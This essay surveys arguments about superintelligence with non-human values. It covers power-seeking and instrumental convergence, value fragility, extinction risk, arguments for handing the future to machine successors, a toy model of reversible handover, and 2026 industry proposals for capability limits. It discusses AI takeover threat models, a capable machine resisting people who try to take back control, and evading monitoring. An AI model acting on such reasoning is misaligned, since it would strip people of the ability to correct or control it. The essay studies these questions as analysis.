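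The argument also assumes that the machine's goal extends into the future. A translation program whose only goal is to translate the current page has little reason to care what happens after it finishes. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further, denying that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all. Bostrom himself notes that people sometimes choose to change their goals, as when someone decides to have a child, expecting to come to love it for its own sake.

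Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the idea that agents will seek power. He proves that agents with randomly chosen goals tend to prefer positions that let them bring about a wider range of results. But he also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will choose. For example, an agent facing four possible outcomes might have to choose between ruling one out, which leaves the other three equally likely, and raising the probability of one to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each.

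| Agent | Chance of success if it rules one out | Chance of success if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: any outcome but one will do | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: only one outcome will do | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection from the worst outcome, and the other wants a better chance of the best one. Someone who knows nothing about their goals cannot say which option gives more power.

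The prediction that an agent will seek power is strongest if the agent could gain nearly total control, because that would let it bring about almost anything it wanted. The prediction is weaker in a world with many powerful rivals, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's values, it is no more likely to dislike seizing power than to be attracted to it. But developers know something about the values they are training for, and many try to instil a dislike of seizing power.

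In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also finds that agents with random desires tend to preserve those desires and leave less to chance. But according to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to deal with.

### What pulls a machine's values towards ours, and away

A language model learns most of what it knows about goals from human writing, and human feedback then favours goals that people approve of. *orthogonality is expensive* argues that such models can readily pursue any goal that a human might plausibly have, which is a much smaller range than all possible goals. But that range includes conquest and revenge. The evidence discussed earlier also suggests that what language models learn in post-training does not always carry over to new situations.

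A machine's values might also resemble ours because it lives in the same world as people. A machine that works with people has to predict them and honour agreements, so it has practical reasons to understand trust. Bostrom warns against relying on such reasons, because a machine that cooperates only for what it gains will stop once it can gain more by other means.

A machine's needs differ from ours. Bostrom points out that even an alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, because it evolved, while a machine need not care about any of these. Copying could make the difference larger. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to mind losing one copy, and may try to preserve its goals instead. Human ideas about murder and equal votes assume that individuals cannot quickly make many copies of themselves. People also behave decently partly because they need others'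 goodwill, which a very powerful machine would not need.

How developers train machines may matter most. Reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards whatever gets the task done, and *orthogonality is expensive* predicts that alignment will become harder as this kind of training grows. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that competition between self-improving agents would favour those that value intelligence and keeping their options open, rather than those with human morality or a goal such as making paperclips. That prediction assumes fairly free competition, but developers and governments could still influence which agents spread.

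A superintelligence built much like today's language models would therefore probably have values that people could recognise, though it might weigh them very differently. The more its training consists of succeeding at long tasks, the less reason there is to expect recognisable values.

### How soon?

Forecasters have recently begun to expect advanced AI sooner. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that an AI able to replace a company's whole team of human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them gave such an AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

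Their main evidence is a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues extended recent trends in several ways, most of which gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly and say their models may contain errors, but they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

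Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is somewhat more cautious and now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many sceptics remain.

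## Would it be good to build such a machine?

People who disagree about whether to build a superintelligence with unfamiliar values are often picturing different machines. One machine might compose and enjoy music that no human could follow. Another might turn the planet into paperclips, with no one, including the machine, enjoying the result. Both have values unlike ours, but only the second would leave a future we would consider worthless. The dispute is mostly about how likely each kind of machine is and how to judge the many cases in between.

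### How much could a machine get wrong?

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings pursuing pleasures he could never understand, but he doubts it would come about unless whoever shapes the future has inherited human values in detail. To show why, he removes one value at a time. A machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. One that wanted our feelings but did not care whether they matched reality might feel that it had helped a friend when it had no friends. One that valued everything we do except conscious experience might make great discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky doesn't think every such omission would ruin the future, but he thinks several would.

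*On the fragility of values* makes this more precise with a toy model. Suppose a good world needs a hundred things, such as friendship and autonomy, and is only as good as whichever it has least of:

$$U = \min(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_{100})$$

If the machine's makers forget autonomy, it puts no effort into autonomy, and $U$ can fall to zero however much friendship there is. Adding something pointless does much less harm. Let the machine maximise $U + W$, where $W$ is the value it places on paperclips and always lies between 0 and 1. If it chooses world $a$, and $b$ is the best world for people, then

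$$U(a) + W(a) \ge U(b) + W(b), \quad\text{so}\quad U(b) - U(a) \le W(a) - W(b) \le 1$$

If the best world scores 1,000, people lose at most a thousandth of it. In this model, values are fragile while someone is writing them down but fairly robust afterwards.

One reader objected that a thing can be plentiful without anyone aiming at it, as carbon dioxide is today. Likewise, a machine might leave people their autonomy because independent people were useful to it, but then it would have no reason to continue once they stopped being useful. Taking the minimum is also the harshest way to combine values. If the hundred things were added together and each mattered equally, forgetting one would reduce the total by a hundredth. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that some human values work more like a minimum, but nobody knows how many.

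Value fragility also depends on power. *Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines it as the claim that slightly different values lead to importantly different outcomes under extreme optimisation. A baker with slightly odd priorities does little harm, but a machine with the same priorities could ruin the world if it controlled everything and pursued them as far as possible. One response is to prevent any single machine from gaining that much control, although Carlsmith has not seen a strong explanation of why having several powerful machines would help much.

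### Extinction and consent

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict human extinction rather than a dull future. Nobody can read a modern AI's internal numbers well enough to identify its goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect those goals to differ from whatever the training rewarded. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but their descendants put calorie-free sweetener in their coffee. Since more matter and energy would help with almost any goal, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to kill people as a side effect of taking these resources, or to stop people from building a rival. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one, so Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence.

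The most doubtful step is the one from a machine having strange wants to its having no concern for people at all. Earth receives less than half a billionth of the sun's light, so a machine that cared about people even slightly could leave them that light and lose almost nothing. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks such slight kindness is plausible because people are somewhat kind to animals. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that Bernard Arnault, whose fortune was then about $170 billion, would not give a stranger $77 just because it was a similarly tiny share of his wealth. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people will be safe merely because sparing them would take so little of the machine's resources. But Arnault might well give $77 to someone he cared about, and the comparison doesn't show that a machine trained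 on human writing would care about no one.

The evidence does not justify the certainty in the book's title, but the argument still matters because even a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 400 million deaths.

A separate objection is that hardly anyone has agreed to run this risk. A few companies are making a choice that affects everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot. Defenders can reply that nobody asked everyone's permission before introducing the car, and that delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it, such as patients who will die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured. That harm is serious. But societies could change their minds about cars after seeing their effects, and those patients' governments can still fund other research, whereas nobody could reverse human extinction.

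### Machines as heirs

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought people should be glad to have such successors. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described intelligent machines as descendants that would inherit our culture instead of our genes. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. He reasoned that no government represents humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will end up with the most power. He thinks people can choose to see the machines as their offspring and take pride in them.

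Even if all of Sutton's steps are right, they show only that succession will happen, not that it would be good. The comparison with offspring may also fail. Children usually turn out tolerable to their parents because they share their parents' inborn drives and grow up in their home, and a machine trained to complete long programming tasks might have neither advantage. Christiano suggests that it would be just as accurate to compare AI to the companies people create, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxy in pursuit of something like profit.

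Danaher makes a more modest case in *Why we should create artificial offspring*. He argues that creating beings with a mix of human and non-human qualities could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would continue after we die. This is a reason to want heirs who resemble us in some ways, without requiring people to leave.

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that people should eventually arrange their own extinction. He assumes that engineers will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait they choose, including consciousness, and will find it fairly easy to leave out human vices. When it comes to climate change, most people think it wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small gain today, even though today's choices affect which people will be born. Shiller sees no good way to accept this while denying that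 we should make future generations much better off when that would require only a small sacrifice from us. He concludes that if artificial people would live far better lives on the same land and energy, we should use those resources for them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways of replacing humans with artificial creatures. Instead, each human generation would be smaller than the last, and the final one would have its artificial descendants for company. Some critics say hardship gives human life its depth. Shiller answers that designers could include hardship in artificial lives too, and that evolution is unlikely to have given people exactly the right amount. Others value human beings for adding to the world's diversity. He replies that artificial creatures could vary much more than people do, and that a few small human communities could remain.

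Shiller's assumption that vices will be easy to leave out looks doubtful now. Developers have struggled to make a language model honest in unfamiliar situations, and his proposal requires machines that are reliably wise, loyal and caring. His rule against force would also make replacement difficult. If 1% of people declined to be replaced and had three children per couple, and their descendants did the same, their numbers would grow by half every generation.

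A deeper reply comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who argued that valuing something gives a person a reason to keep it even when something slightly better could replace it. A mother, for example, would not swap her son for a happier boy. Shiller regards attachment to our own species as a bias like favouritism towards one's own race, but people can have the kind of attachment Cohen describes without thinking that anyone else matters less. This attachment would be a weaker reason against replacing humans if the replacements' lives were vastly better. Shiller accepts that readers can also treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

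Dan Faggella, who hosts the podcast The Trajectory, asks what would make a machine a "worthy successor", one that deserved to steer the future beyond humanity. He considers consciousness and the ability to keep developing into new forms most important. Setting a standard is better than welcoming any successor. But there is no agreed test for machine consciousness, so nobody could yet check whether a machine met his standard.

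### When would an unaligned machine be worth having?

In 2018, Christiano asked which machines would make good successors even if they were unaligned, meaning that they did not try to do what people want. He counted a machine as a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned machine. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned machine is worth 1, a good successor must be worth more than 0.9. He guessed that an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to align it, but said that more thought could move that figure to zero or to above 90%.

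Christiano warns against confusing a machine that deserves kindness with one whose choices would make the future good. A conscious machine might suffer, which would be a reason not to mistreat it, but it might still want something terrible. Developers will also be able to train machines to seem sympathetic, so seeming sympathetic would be poor evidence that a machine deserves kindness or would make good choices.

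Treating machines well could conflict with keeping people safe. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) argues that if AI systems deserve moral consideration, developers would find it extremely hard to avoid both mistreating them and creating dangerous ones. Developers now deceive models to test them, rewrite their motives and switch them off. These precautions are sensible with a tool but would be gravely wrong if done to a person.

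Christiano's example of a good unaligned machine is a computer simulation in which evolution produces an intelligent civilisation, to which people then hand control. He finds this attractive because of the golden rule, since he would want the same treatment in the simulated beings' position. People could first test whether the civilisation would make the same offer to others. One reader objected that such beings would be good successors only because their values resembled ours, which makes them aligned in the sense that matters. This objection seems right, and it limits what the example can show about alien values. But the example also suggests that a machine could have good values without its makers specifying any, if the process that formed them was similar enough to the one that formed ours.

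*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* takes a more favourable view. It argues that many people think a future run by unaligned AI would be worth almost nothing because they picture the paperclip maximiser. A total utilitarian wants as much well-being as possible, whoever has it, and so has no clear reason to prefer a future under human control if unaligned machines could be at least as conscious as people. The essay accepts that alignment is much more clearly worthwhile for anyone who cares particularly about people alive today or about the human species.

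However, consciousness alone would not make the machines' lives good. Sotala and Lukas Gloor warned in 2017 that a superintelligence indifferent to suffering might create huge numbers of workers able to feel pain, if pain turned out to be an efficient way to control them. Creating those workers would add consciousness to the world but make the world worse.

### Could unfamiliar values correct ours?

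Human values have many faults. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after short lives in cramped sheds. The delegates who denied black men the vote in Pennsylvania in 1838 were not unusual for their time. Shiller describes humans as callous and cruel to each other and biased by group membership, and sees no reason to pass these traits on. A machine with no species, tribe or family of its own might judge more fairly between people, or between people and other animals.

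Yudkowsky would reply that people can call this an improvement only by their own standards. The opponents of slavery succeeded partly by appealing to things their audience already cared about, such as liberty and the pain of separating a mother from her child. A machine would need to share enough of our values to begin improving them. Otherwise, its impartiality could lead it to conclusions few people would accept. In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth, because life in the wild involves so much suffering, and give its resources to artificial creatures too.

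In his 2024 essays on otherness and control, Carlsmith points out that if small differences in values are disastrous under extreme optimisation, people have the same reason to fear each other. Two neighbours who both love their children may disagree about animals, equality or God, and each might dislike the world the other would build with unlimited power. A person convinced by the fragility argument might then reason as tyrants do and conclude that they should take control before anyone else does.

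People with incompatible ideas of a good life can still respect each other's property and freedom, trade, and settle disputes by agreed rules. Carlsmith wants people to treat AI more in this spirit, and to be gentle towards minds that might matter morally, but he does not think gentleness is enough to keep anyone safe. He gives the example of Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaskan grizzly bears and believed he had earned their trust, until one killed and ate him in 2003. Rules of mutual respect also work best when each side can enforce them, and a superintelligence might not need our cooperation.

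### Would human-like values be safer?

History suggests that the safety of giving a machine values like ours would depend a great deal on how much power it had. Leopold II was king of Belgium, where a constitution and a parliament restrained him. For more than twenty years he was also the absolute ruler of the Congo Free State, where his agents took hostages and mutilated people to make others collect rubber. He had the same values in both places. Racism explains part of the difference in how he treated the two populations, but Belgians could also resist him in ways that the Congolese could not.

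A superintelligence with Leopold's values could do more harm than he did. People enjoy status, resent insults and want revenge. A machine that valued only paperclips would have no interest in making anyone suffer for its own sake, but one with the full range of human motives might. A machine whose values were almost right could also be worse than one that was indifferent to us. For example, a machine that valued keeping people alive, but not their happiness or freedom, might preserve them for centuries in conditions they would do anything to escape.

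Human values have an advantage that is hard to replace. Some people who gain great power still care about those who have none, and people built the constitutions and courts that restrain the rest. This is a reason to copy sympathy and conscience but leave out the hostile drives, as Byrnes proposes, and to keep limits on the machine's power even if the copying seems to have worked. Because Leopold's power in Belgium was limited, his subjects there did not have to rely on his good character.

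### If the choice can be undone

Both sides' conclusions depend on how good they think human values are and on whether a handover would be permanent. Suppose the best possible future is worth 1, and a future in which people stay in charge is worth 0.6 because they would keep making some cruel mistakes. If a machine takes over instead, there is a probability $p$ that its values are better than ours and produce a future worth 1. Otherwise, they produce a future worth 0.

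If the handover is permanent, its expected value is $p$. If people can recognise a mistake and take back control, losing 0.05 by doing so, the expected value is $p + 0.55(1-p)$.

| Chance that the machine's values are better | People stay in charge | Permanent handover | Handover people can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.595 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.685 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.865 |

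A permanent handover is worthwhile only if the machine's values are more than 60% likely to be better, but one that people can undo is worthwhile at about 11%. Someone who values human rule at 0.2 because of factory farming would accept even a permanent handover at a 21% chance of better values, while someone who values it at 0.95 would almost never accept one. The bad outcome could also be worse than nothing, for example −1 if the machine creates suffering on a vast scale. A permanent handover with a 70% chance of better values would then be worth only 0.4.

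The last column assumes that taking back control always works. If the chance that the machine's values are better is 30%, taking back control has to work at least 78% of the time for the handover to beat staying in charge, and a very capable machine would usually have reason to resist. Waiting looks better than handing over now. If people could find out whether the machine's values were better before giving it any power, and waiting did no harm, a 30% chance would be worth $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.72$. This is close to Christiano's main reason for preferring an aligned machine even to an unaligned one that is probably good, which is that people who stay in charge can still hand over later, after more thought.

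The power to undo a handover protects people from the machine's moral mistakes, but it has a drawback that isn't in the table. People would judge the machine by the values they have now, so this power also protects their own moral mistakes from correction. A plantation owner in 1800 would have considered the machine a failure if it freed his slaves, and would have taken back control.

### Who wants limits?

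In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The institute published the statement with a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured the current fast, largely unregulated development. The institute wants restrictions and chose the questions, but the gap is too wide for wording alone to explain. People in other countries may think differently.

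Developers have begun to propose their own limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond our understanding. On this view, good values alone would not justify building such a machine.

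OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the yardstick, which is $e$ raised to the average of the pretraining penalty $-\ln p$ over a large amount of text. An average of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

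Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own record of the average penalty, known as pretraining loss, and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He also saw three problems with relying on loss. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability, against o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also change their training so that the loss looked worse without making the model any weaker.

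Kaplan's third worry is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to cause unintended behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning environments contributed to recent incidents. A limit meant to keep people in control could then encourage the training that gives the least reason to expect recognisable values. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

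Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants some restrictions written into law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposed principles, which include risk assessments, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Under Amodei's and OpenAI's proposals, companies would keep building more capable machines in stages, whereas the 2025 statement would make them wait until the public had agreed.
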